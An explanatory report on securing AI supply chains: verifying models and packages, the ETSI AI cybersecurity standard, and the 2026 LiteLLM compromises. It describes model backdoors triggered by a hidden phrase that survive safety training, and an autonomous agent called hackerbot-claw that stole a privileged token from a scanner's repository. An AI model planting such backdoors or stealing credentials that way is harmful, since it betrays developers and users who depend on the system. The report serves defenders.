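# Securing the AI supply chain and AI-related assets: models, data, prompts and logs

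## What an AI system is made of and how its parts are checked

An AI supply chain is everything from outside that goes into an AI system, such as software packages, pre-trained models, datasets and rented computing, and the people and services that deliver it. Few developers make all of this themselves. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool at the end of a chain in which text-recognition software feeds a text extractor, whose output feeds a model that rates candidates.

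A developer must also protect its own AI-related assets, which include models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation, logs and test results. Securing an AI system means checking what comes in from outside, keeping track of what the developer already holds, and guarding both against tampering, theft and loss for as long as the system runs.

### A customer-support assistant and its suppliers

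Suppose an online furniture shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. Its developers download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, because training a language model from scratch would cost far more than the shop could spend. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) they make up the model. A model with seven billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, and nothing in the file is recognizable as a rule about refunds.

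The download comes from a model hub, a website where people publish models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face, which has over three million models and one million datasets according to its *Hub documentation*. Each is stored in a folder with a history of its changes, and models can include a "model card" describing their limits. The publisher may not be the laboratory that trained the model. In a report on its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) describes individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and republish other people's models, and who now influence much of what ordinary users can run. The shop's copy may well come from one of them.

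A gateway package is software that passes each question from the shop's website to a model and returns the answer. LiteLLM, an open-source example, gives developers one interface to more than 100 models, according to its *Getting Started* page. The shop uses a gateway to send routine questions to its own model and hard ones to an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers. To do this, the gateway needs the shop's credential (a key, token or password that grants access to a service). Because it has this credential and handles every question and answer, the gateway has access to most of what the shop would want to protect. A single line of code can forward the questions and answers to a logging tool.

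Developers install the gateway from a package registry, a public store of software libraries. For Python, this registry is PyPI. The installation also brings in the gateway's dependencies, the other packages it needs to run.

The developers add the remaining parts. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In this case, the dataset is a few years of support tickets that a contractor has cleaned and labelled. They write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's message. They also store the conversations with the customers' ratings, both to settle disputes and to use the best-rated answers in the next round of fine-tuning.

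| Part | Who supplies it | What the shop holds |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | An AI laboratory, perhaps a republisher, and the hub | The downloaded copy and the fine-tuned weights |
| Gateway package | An open-source project and its dependencies, through PyPI | The installed software, its settings and the provider's key |
| Fine-tuning data | Past customers, support staff, a labelling contractor | The dataset and the record of where it came from |
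| System prompt | The shop's own staff | The text and its earlier versions |
| Stored conversations | Customers, the shop's model and the inference provider's model | Logs and ratings |

Even this modest list leaves out most of the software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that have documented production use and together fill every role in building and running an AI system. It found 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For each line in a project that the developer picked, dependencies added nearly four more. The furniture shop would need only some of the 48 projects, so its total would be smaller. But the count is an underestimate for the stack the paper studied, because it omits the indirect dependencies of the C and C++ projects.

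### Tampering, exposure and loss

Security engineers classify harm by whether it affects integrity, confidentiality or availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines all three in its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*.

Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. An intruder violates the assistant's integrity by editing the shop's system prompt so that customers who ask for a refund get a link to a fake payment page. The assistant stays online, still answers politely, and shows no error message.

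Confidentiality means limiting who may see information. Here the obvious target is the stored conversations, which contain many names, addresses and complaints. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the shop may learn of the theft only when the copy turns up somewhere.

Availability means timely and reliable access, and it can fail without an attacker. For about two weeks in August 2026, some PyPI users got intermittent errors when they downloaded files, and their installations failed. PyPI's *Incident Report* traces the errors to a misconfigured machine at Fastly, the company that delivers its files, and to mistakes in PyPI's own settings. If the shop had needed a new server during those two weeks and kept no copy of the gateway package, its assistant might have stayed offline.

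The categories partly overlap. Deleting the fine-tuning data is "destruction", which NIST's wording places under integrity, but the shop also loses access to the data. An intruder with one stolen credential that opens the right storage account can read the conversations, alter the training data and then delete both.

### Checking a part before use

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries recommend checks for each part of an AI system. They advise organisations to keep outside data on isolated machines until tests have found nothing malicious in it. For models, they recommend file formats that cannot carry executable code, behaviour tests on arrival and at intervals afterwards, and a registry of the exact versions the organisation has tested and approved. They also advise organisations to scan software for malware, give it only the permissions it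 needs, vet suppliers and set contract terms with them. Finally, they recommend an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in the system. Government guidelines from 2023 and a later European standard set similar expectations for developers.

Much of this checking relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. According to NIST's glossary, changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different value. The shop can therefore check whether its 15-gigabyte download matches the publisher's file by computing the download's hash and comparing it with the one the publisher announced. This check fails if the attacker controls the page that displays the hash, because an attacker who replaces the file can then replace the hash too.

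A digital signature addresses that weakness. The publisher signs the data with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but signing does not keep the data secret. According to NIST's entry on *digital signature*, a signature provides evidence of where the data came from and that it has not changed, and it prevents the signer from later denying the signature.

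The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and don't detect changes made before publication. If the publisher's own model contains a backdoor, the shop will receive the model intact and correctly signed. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. The assistant might approve any refund when the message contains an odd phrase, for example. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this because no tester would think to type the phrase.

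Even simple checks are not widely used. On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, a signed statement about how a component was made (PyPI, 2025). That year, users created more than 130,000 new projects, and the registry processed over 2,000 malware reports. Its staff handled 66% of the reports within four hours and 92% within a day. That is fast for people, but an automated system that always installs the newest versions can pick up a malicious release in minutes.

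Checks on models look weaker. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories. It then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used such models. No pattern included a step to verify where the model came from, and some developers had switched on a setting that lets a model's repository run its own code.

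Finding a model's name in a file does not prove that anyone loaded it, and the most frequently mentioned flagged model is one of Hugging Face's own test files. A search for frequent patterns can also miss the few developers who verify models, or a company that checks models before they reach its code. Still, if verification were common among these projects, the search should have found some trace of it.

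### Why a model is harder to check than a program

A developer can read the gateway's source code, or compare today's system prompt with last month's line by line. Cesarano and Monperrus call these symbolic artifacts because their behaviour follows from instructions that a person can inspect. They class weights as trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection. Malware scanners help with hostile code in a model file, but NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, concludes that finding a planted behaviour in the weights requires new methods. It also cites experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training, so the shop cannot rely on fine-tuning with its own tickets to remove one. Among other things, NIST suggests treating the model as an untrusted component. For the shop, that could mean setting a refund limit in ordinary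 code, which applies whatever the model writes.

Data shapes an AI system's behaviour in a way that it does not in most software. The shop can change how its assistant behaves by changing the tickets, without changing any code, so anyone who can add tickets has some influence over the assistant. Customers also have some once their rated conversations are used in training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small set of extra weights that loads alongside a model, can also change behaviour without altering the base weights, so a hash check on the base model would still pass.

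Cesarano and Monperrus give three structural reasons why the usual defences fall short: non-determinism, behavioural coupling and multi-parent lineage.

One of the best checks for ordinary software is the reproducible build, in which an independent party compiles the published source code again in the same environment and compares hashes. A mismatch reveals tampering. This check does not work for AI training, which is non-deterministic. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors do not always add in the same order, and the tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. Two untampered runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. An attacker inside the training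 cluster could produce a backdoored model with valid documentation. Cesarano and Monperrus propose keeping hash checks for the steps that do repeat exactly, such as preparing the data or converting the file, so that only the training step has to rely on evidence about how it was run.

Behavioural coupling is a more everyday problem. An ordinary software project has a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, and installation tools can refuse incompatible combinations. No such list records that the shop's system prompt suits one version of one model, or that an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. When a coupling breaks, the system doesn't crash, but its answers get worse while the dashboards show normal speed and few errors. If the inference provider changes its model, the shop cannot go back to the old one because it never had the weights. Cesarano and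 Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no earlier version for customers to select. They would like a lockfile for whole AI systems, but concede that it could not bind a provider that has sole control of the versions.

A model's lineage is the set of models and datasets it was made from. A fine-tuned model comes from a base model and a dataset. A distilled model is trained to imitate a larger model's outputs, so its lineage includes that model as well as its training data. Merging averages the weights of several models into a new one, with no training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, and Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 for Alibaba's Qwen family.

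When a dataset or model turns out to be bad, someone has to find everything built from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Developers had trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on this dataset, which pairs five billion images with text. The Observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on the data where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate this because no software connected the dataset to the models built from it.

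Hugging Face's records are not enough to trace which model another was built from, because publishers don't have to name a parent model and nobody verifies the ones they name. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models there document no parent. The paper's tool tries to identify a model's parent from its weights. It compares weights sampled from the same positions in each model, which works because fine-tuning changes them only slightly. In a test with 15 published models and eight candidate ancestors, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find and produced no false matches.

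Merges yield to the same sampling. If a model is 60% of one parent and 40% of another, then so, very nearly, is each sampled number, and a statistical fit can recover the proportions. The difficulty is that parents with a common ancestor are almost identical, which makes a plain fit useless. Bin Adil and Aamir require the shares to add up to one and fit the differences from the common ancestor instead:

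y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

Here y stands for the merged model's samples, x₀ for the ancestor's, x₁ and x₂ for the parents', and the β values are the parents' shares. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates came within 0.011 of the true shares. The method does not work on distilled models, because a student model copies its teacher's answers, not its weights.

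## What the 2023 guidelines and the European standard ask of developers

The European standard EN 304 223 lists the checks and records expected of developers. It grew out of guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with partner agencies in November 2023. Neither document is law, though the EU has passed a separate law with cybersecurity rules for some AI systems.

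### From guidelines to a standard

The 2023 guidelines recommend that developers assess and monitor the security of their supply chain for as long as the system runs, and hold suppliers to the standards they apply to their other software. For their most important systems, developers should be ready to switch to an alternative if a component no longer meets their security criteria. They should also treat external models as untrusted code, and scan and isolate them.

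The developer also knows where its models, data, prompts, logs and other assets are, and can restore a known good state (a saved version it trusts) after a compromise. It treats logs as sensitive data, so the furniture shop would guard its stored conversations as closely as its customer database. It also documents how it made and runs its models, datasets and system prompts.

The guidelines put most of the security burden on suppliers. A company that builds on someone else's component usually cannot see enough of it to judge the risks, so the supplier should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain.

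The UK government then turned this advice into numbered provisions in its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which it intended as the basis of a global standard. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents had endorsed the government's plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, first published that standard as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It has 13 principles, broken down into 72 items that an organisation can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to its *A world first* (2026), and adopted the European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December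 2025. The provisions hardly differ from those in the UK code.

### Developers, system operators and data custodians

ETSI divides most of the duties among three roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys one in its own infrastructure or maintains it. A data custodian controls permissions to use the data and looks after its integrity. One organisation can have several roles. The furniture shop has all three because it fine-tunes the model, runs the assistant and sets the rules for its support tickets. If it bought a finished assistant, the seller would be the developer and would do most of the documentation.

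The definition of a developer covers individuals and includes adapting a model, so it applies to someone who compresses a laboratory's model at home and republishes it. ETSI's definitions don't clearly cover a model hub that only hosts other people's files, although many developers get their models from one. The UK government says companies that offer models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope, and refers them to its general codes on software and governance.

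### What the provisions require and recommend

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company can therefore meet the standard without following any of its recommendations. The table shows which word the standard uses for each role in some of the main duties.

| Duty | Developer | System operator | Data custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets | shall | shall | shall |
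| Check and clean data and inputs | shall | shall | shall |
| Assess external suppliers | shall | shall | – |
| Re-run evaluations on released models | shall | shall | – |
| Justify using poorly documented components | – | shall | – |
| Publish hashes of shared model components | shall | – | – |
| Record the source and date of public training data | should | – | – |
| Log changes to system prompts | should | – | – |
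| Be able to restore a known good state | – | should | – |
| Log system and user actions | – | shall | – |
| Analyse those logs | – | should | – |

**Suppliers and components.** The duty to assess suppliers comes under Principle 2, on design. Anyone who uses an external component must carry out a risk assessment and due diligence that cover risks specific to AI. Anyone who works with an external provider must do due diligence on the provider and should ensure that it follows the standard. The furniture shop would have to assess both its gateway package and its inference provider. It could put security terms in its contract with the provider. It probably has no contract with the volunteers who write an open-source package, so it can only inspect their work and decide whether to use it.

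Principle 7 covers the rest of the supply chain, starting with a general duty to follow secure software supply chain processes. Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the shop cannot rely on the scores on a model card alone. Its own tests might reveal that a compressed copy answers worse than the original, but they would probably miss a backdoor.

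An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing. One acceptable reason is that nobody else supplies the component. The operator must then assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and share the justification with end-users in an accessible form. This could affect many systems, because most models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed. Operators must also tell end-users before updating a model. The standard has no equivalent to the 2023 advice to be ready to switch.

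**Assets.** Principle 5 requires all three roles to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on one another. ETSI prescribes no format for it. The shop's inventory would include the dependency between its system prompt and a particular model version. The standard doesn't define "assets", so the list in the 2023 guidelines, which includes user feedback, logs and test results, remains the better guide to what belongs in the inventory. The three roles must also have tools to track, authenticate, secure and control versions of their assets.

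Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, but the ability to restore a known good state is only a recommendation. This is odd, because a recovery plan is of little use without a good state to restore. Suppose an intruder plants false tickets in the shop's fine-tuning data in March and the staff notice in June. The staff need a copy of the data from February and a copy of the weights from before they trained on the false tickets. If they kept only last week's backup, restoring it would bring back the false tickets and the weights trained on them.

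Everyone with access to sensitive data, including end-users, must protect it from unauthorised access. Developers, operators and custodians must check and clean data when they design a model, and again whenever they revise the model in response to user feedback. The shop therefore has to screen its best-rated conversations before training on them, as it did the original tickets. Developers must give "proportionate" protection to weights or training data that could be confidential. The EU's AI Act places separate security duties on developers of the most capable models.

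**Documentation.** Principle 8 requires developers to keep an audit trail of the system's design and of their plans for maintaining it after release. They should share this documentation with operators and custodians. It should cover details such as the sources of the training data, the system's limits and likely failures, and how long data is kept. When developers give others a model component, they must publish its hash. The 2023 guidelines also mention signatures, which protect better than a hash alone, and apply the advice to datasets as well.

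Developers must document how they obtained training data from public sources, where it came from and how they used it. ETSI requires this because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record should include at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If an attacker altered a page for two days in May, a developer who recorded only its address cannot tell whether the training set contains the altered version.

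Developers should also keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works. This is worded as a recommendation, although Principle 2 requires an audit trail covering prompt management over the system's life. A developer with no record of who changed a prompt would struggle to show that it meets that requirement.

**Monitoring.** Under Principle 12, operators must log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. Analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour is recommended but not required. Operators and developers should also watch for sudden or gradual changes in performance, and monitor the system's internal states where this helps security. The shop could monitor the internal states of its own model, but not those of the inference provider's model.

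The principle contains nothing about protecting the logs themselves. The general duty to protect sensitive data probably covers them, although ETSI's examples there are training and test data. The 2023 guidelines are clearer on this point, which matters because the duty to log creates more material for an attacker to steal.

Principle 13 covers disposal. It applies when an organisation transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model, or retires a system. In either case, the organisation must involve the data custodians. When it transfers or shares ownership, it must securely dispose of the assets so that security problems don't pass from one system to another. When it retires a system, it must securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The shop would have to decide whether that phrase includes its fine-tuned weights. It would be wise to assume so, because attackers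 can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model.

### A voluntary standard beside a binding law

The European standard remains voluntary for companies. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but that deadline does not apply to developers. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for its version lists no associated EU directive or regulation (EVS, 2025). A customer can still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

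For checking compliance, the standard refers readers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, on conformity assessment, which means establishing whether a system meets a standard's requirements. This document was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK. It is also not among the four documents featured on the committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, but its absence from such a short list is only weak evidence that ETSI has yet to publish it.

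ETSI did publish a different specification that month, TS 104 008, which sets out a method for assessing AI systems continuously. ETSI (2026) argues that a single audit is no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. The method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security, so it is much broader than a test of the 72 items.

This weakens a claim made for the standard by Mueck (2026), who chairs ETSI's board. In *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, Mueck writes that customers no longer need to trust a manufacturer's vaguely documented security, because compliance assures them that the manufacturer has considered the key principles. Compliance gives that assurance only if someone has checked the manufacturer's claim to comply, and without an agreed method two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

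The binding rules are in the EU's AI Act. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, including by poisoning training data or tampering with pre-trained components. The Act's high-risk category includes software for selecting job applicants, so it would probably cover the hiring tool mentioned at the start of this report, but probably not the furniture shop's assistant.

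A harmonised standard is one written to support an EU law. Mueck explains that once the EU lists such a standard in its *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the law. Nothing in the Estonian catalogue entry suggests that EN 304 223 has this status. ETSI describes it more loosely as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and has published a mapping of the standard's requirements to the Act.

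Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standard intended for Article 15(5) at the European Commission's request. They sent out a draft for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) covers only risks specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. Following EN 304 223 is therefore useful preparation for developers of high-risk systems, but they may still have to show compliance with Article 15(5) by other means.

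Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those obligations include Article 15, so as of December 2026 its cybersecurity rules do not yet apply to these systems.

### Outcomes without thresholds

EN 304 223 can be criticised for naming outcomes without specifying what is enough to meet them. Developers must re-run evaluations, but the standard doesn't specify which ones or what result should rule a model out. The shop could count ten questions about refunds as its evaluation of a new model. Operators must apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may consider the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so two companies facing the same risk could spend very different amounts on it and both claim to comply.

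The reply is that a baseline has to fit developers of every size. ETSI includes individuals in its definition of a developer, so the same provisions apply to a hobbyist who adapts a small model and to a laboratory with thousands of staff. The hobbyist could be unable to run tests that the laboratory would find trivial, and a fixed list of tests would soon go out of date. Companion documents can supply the detail. ETSI's implementation guide works through cases such as a company's customer chatbot, a hospital's appointment assistant and a law firm's research tool. For generative AI, ETSI (2026) has promised a further report with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary.

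This is a good argument against a single set of numbers for everyone. It is a less convincing reason to recommend the measures rather than require them, because several take little effort. A log of prompt changes needs only the old text, the new text, a date and a name, and free version-control software records all four. It is just as easy to save the date on which a program downloaded a web page. A one-person company could do both if they were required.

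The draft for the AI Act also suggests that a standard can be more definite when it covers fewer systems. CEN-CENELEC promise objective criteria for judging whether a security measure achieves its goal, and the draft includes a section on acceptance criteria for tests. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. A similar rule in EN 304 223 would let the hobbyist do less than the laboratory while requiring both to explain their choices.

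## LiteLLM: a widely used package compromised twice in 2026

Under the European standard, the furniture shop would have to assess its gateway package before using it. LiteLLM, the open-source gateway described earlier, shows how much that assessment would need to cover, because attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026 and again in October, using a different route each time.

### Why a gateway holds so many credentials

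Each model provider has its own request format and issues its own keys. LiteLLM translates each request for the chosen provider, attaches that provider's key and can retry with another provider if the request fails, so it needs every provider's keys in one place.

That makes gateways unusually valuable targets, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post from Mozilla.ai. Mozilla.ai invites readers to switch to its own rival gateway, but the argument applies equally to that product. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month when the post appeared. A thief with a provider's key can run models at the victim's expense. The machine that runs the gateway often also holds keys to databases and cloud accounts.

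Some operators leave their LiteLLM gateways open, so attackers can get in without a supply-chain attack. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways. Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key (the gateway's administrator password) or required no login.

### March: from a security scanner to a stolen publishing key

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and publish each version.

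SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in the Trivy scanner's GitHub repository and stole a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so the intruder may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to move 76 of the 77 version tags on one Trivy component to malicious code. Four minutes later, it published a malicious version of the scanner itself. Because tags can be moved to different code, even developers who requested a specific version by its tag received the attackers' code.

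Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, list three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. LiteLLM's pipeline did not specify which version of the scanner to use, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived keys for publishing to PyPI and to two container image registries. The scanner could therefore read the publishing keys as well as the code it was scanning.

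The attackers used the PyPI key to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They uploaded both directly to the registry and did not change the source code on GitHub. The published package therefore no longer matched the source, and a developer who read the source would have found nothing wrong.

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts, so a machine was at risk once the package was installed, even if nobody used it. The malware gathered cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and the settings in which developers often store provider keys. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own that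 the attackers had registered the day before. It also installed a second program that checked for further instructions, so uninstalling LiteLLM did not clean the machine.

Engineers discovered the attack because a bug made the malware start so many copies of itself that machines ran out of memory, and they traced the crashes to LiteLLM. The AI company FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), hundreds of bots then flooded the public warning on GitHub with spam, and someone using the project owner's account closed it. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account too.

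### How long the March versions were online, and how many people they reached

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, and most later accounts repeat that figure. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI runs the registry and received its first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, well after a 40-minute window would have closed. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its estimate, since it told anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 UTC that they might be affected.

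The download counts differ for a similar reason. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an early count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. HiddenLayer counted 102,293 downloads of version 1.82.8 and 16,846 of version 1.82.7, for a total of 119,139, which matches PyPI's figure of over 119,000. Both counts use PyPI's public download data, so the lower one probably stops too early.

PyPI also calculated that nearly half of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and so fetched the malicious one automatically. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. The malicious version was downloaded 119,139 times in 152 minutes, or 784 times a minute, which is 46% of the normal rate.

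Download counts can overstate the number of victims. One company's build server may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day, and a temporary test machine may have no keys worth stealing.

Counts of affected organisations are even less reliable. In August 2026, several security firms analysed an archive of about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured and linked it to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News (2026) warns that these totals are "not a victim count", because they come from the captured files rather than from the organisations named in them. GitGuardian (2026) attributes the whole archive to the 40 minutes when compromised LiteLLM code was on PyPI.

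The timestamps contradict this. SOCRadar examined the records of 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 of them, or 95%, had records dated before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build. Most of the archive therefore came from the Trivy attack, as did the best-documented loss, the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, attributed that theft to the Trivy attack with high confidence.

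Only 103 organisations first appear on 24 March. Some of them could have run the malicious Trivy, and some of the other 2,085 may also have installed LiteLLM, so 103 isn't a count of LiteLLM's victims either. The number of organisations that lost keys through LiteLLM remains unknown, and 2,500 is a poor estimate of it.

### Why users of the official Docker image escaped

Newer versions on PyPI did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program and everything it needs to run. The image did not install LiteLLM from PyPI, and it pinned each dependency to an exact version.

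Most projects that depended on LiteLLM had no such protection. Of the 2,337 packages that listed it as a dependency, 88% would have allowed a malicious version to be installed, according to a count Willison cites. Some of these packages were popular frameworks for building AI agents, so a developer could install LiteLLM without having heard of it.

PyPI recommends a lockfile that records every package's hash as well as its version. If the lockfile records only versions, the installer accepts whatever file the registry supplies for each version.

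The Docker users were also lucky. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the keys for publishing container images were in the same environment as the PyPI key, so the attackers could probably have replaced the official image too. LiteLLM's pinned dependencies would not have protected anyone who then downloaded it.

### Mercor, and a malicious version of Mistral's library

The March compromise harmed Mercor, which recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to help AI laboratories train their models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach that spring.

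A laboratory has reason to worry about a breach at such a supplier, because the tasks it commissions reveal which abilities it is trying to improve. Unlike a stolen key, that information can't be revoked. But the commercial harm to Mercor was limited. By July the company was telling investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October.

Attackers' descriptions of what they stole are less reliable evidence than a customer's departure, because attackers can charge more for a bigger haul. SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram advertising over 150 gigabytes of compressed data from LiteLLM, Trivy and a related attack. The advertisement is evidence that someone was trying to sell such data, but it does not establish what the bundle contained or which companies the files came from.

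TeamPCP went on to attack other AI packages. On 11 May researchers discovered malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and of two on PyPI. One of the two was mistralai, the Python library for using Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that Mistral had never released the malicious version, 2.4.6. When loaded on a Linux machine, this version downloaded a credential stealer with a file name chosen to resemble Hugging Face's Transformers library. On machines in certain regions, it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file.

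LiteLLM's users were safe this time, even though many of them use Mistral's models, because LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral directly over the web and does not install the library. Developers can't always avoid a dependency this way, but when they can, they have one fewer to check.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

After the March compromise, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with isolated steps and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system that replaces long-lived publishing keys with ones that expire quickly. An attacker could no longer copy a PyPI key and use it weeks later, but in October an attacker took over the pipeline instead.

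*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for AI agents that write code and propose changes to LiteLLM's repositories. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and recorded which keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

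It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token from the organisation owner's account. The agents only needed permission to propose changes, but this token gave full control of every repository. Two-factor authentication did not stop the attacker, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed that check and doesn't ask again before sensitive actions.

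That evening the attacker added temporary branches to two internal repositories. Automated jobs on those branches sent out the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, and the attacker deleted the record of the jobs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker also took tokens for other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to inference providers.

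The release came on 21 October. The attacker first proposed a change to make the pipeline take its code from a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from the real owner's by one hyphen. Strict approval rules blocked the proposal, so the attacker used the real owner's token to switch the rules off.

The one remaining safeguard was release approval. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account on a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release between them, because it was publishing more often than usual. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

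The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC, and container images followed six minutes later. By 11:54 the attacker had deleted the records of the release runs. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The container images remained available for another hour while LiteLLM woke the staff who could remove them. The attack had affected the labels that users rely on to fetch the current or stable image, so using the official Docker image no longer protected everyone.

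The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Like 1.82.8, this version ran whenever Python started. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they believe belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

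### The controls that would have stopped each step

| What went wrong | Control |
|---|---|
| Aqua replaced Trivy's stolen credentials one by one | Revoke all exposed credentials together |
| LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest Trivy | Pin each tool to one version and check its hash |
| The scanner could read the publishing keys | Isolate each step, and give short-lived keys only to the publishing step |
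| The master key still worked after its exposure | Revoke the key, whether or not anyone seems to have seen it |
| The agent platform held the owner's GitHub token | Issue a narrow, short-lived token that can only propose changes |
| One attacker both started and approved a release | Require a second person, on a device that the first person's account can't bypass |
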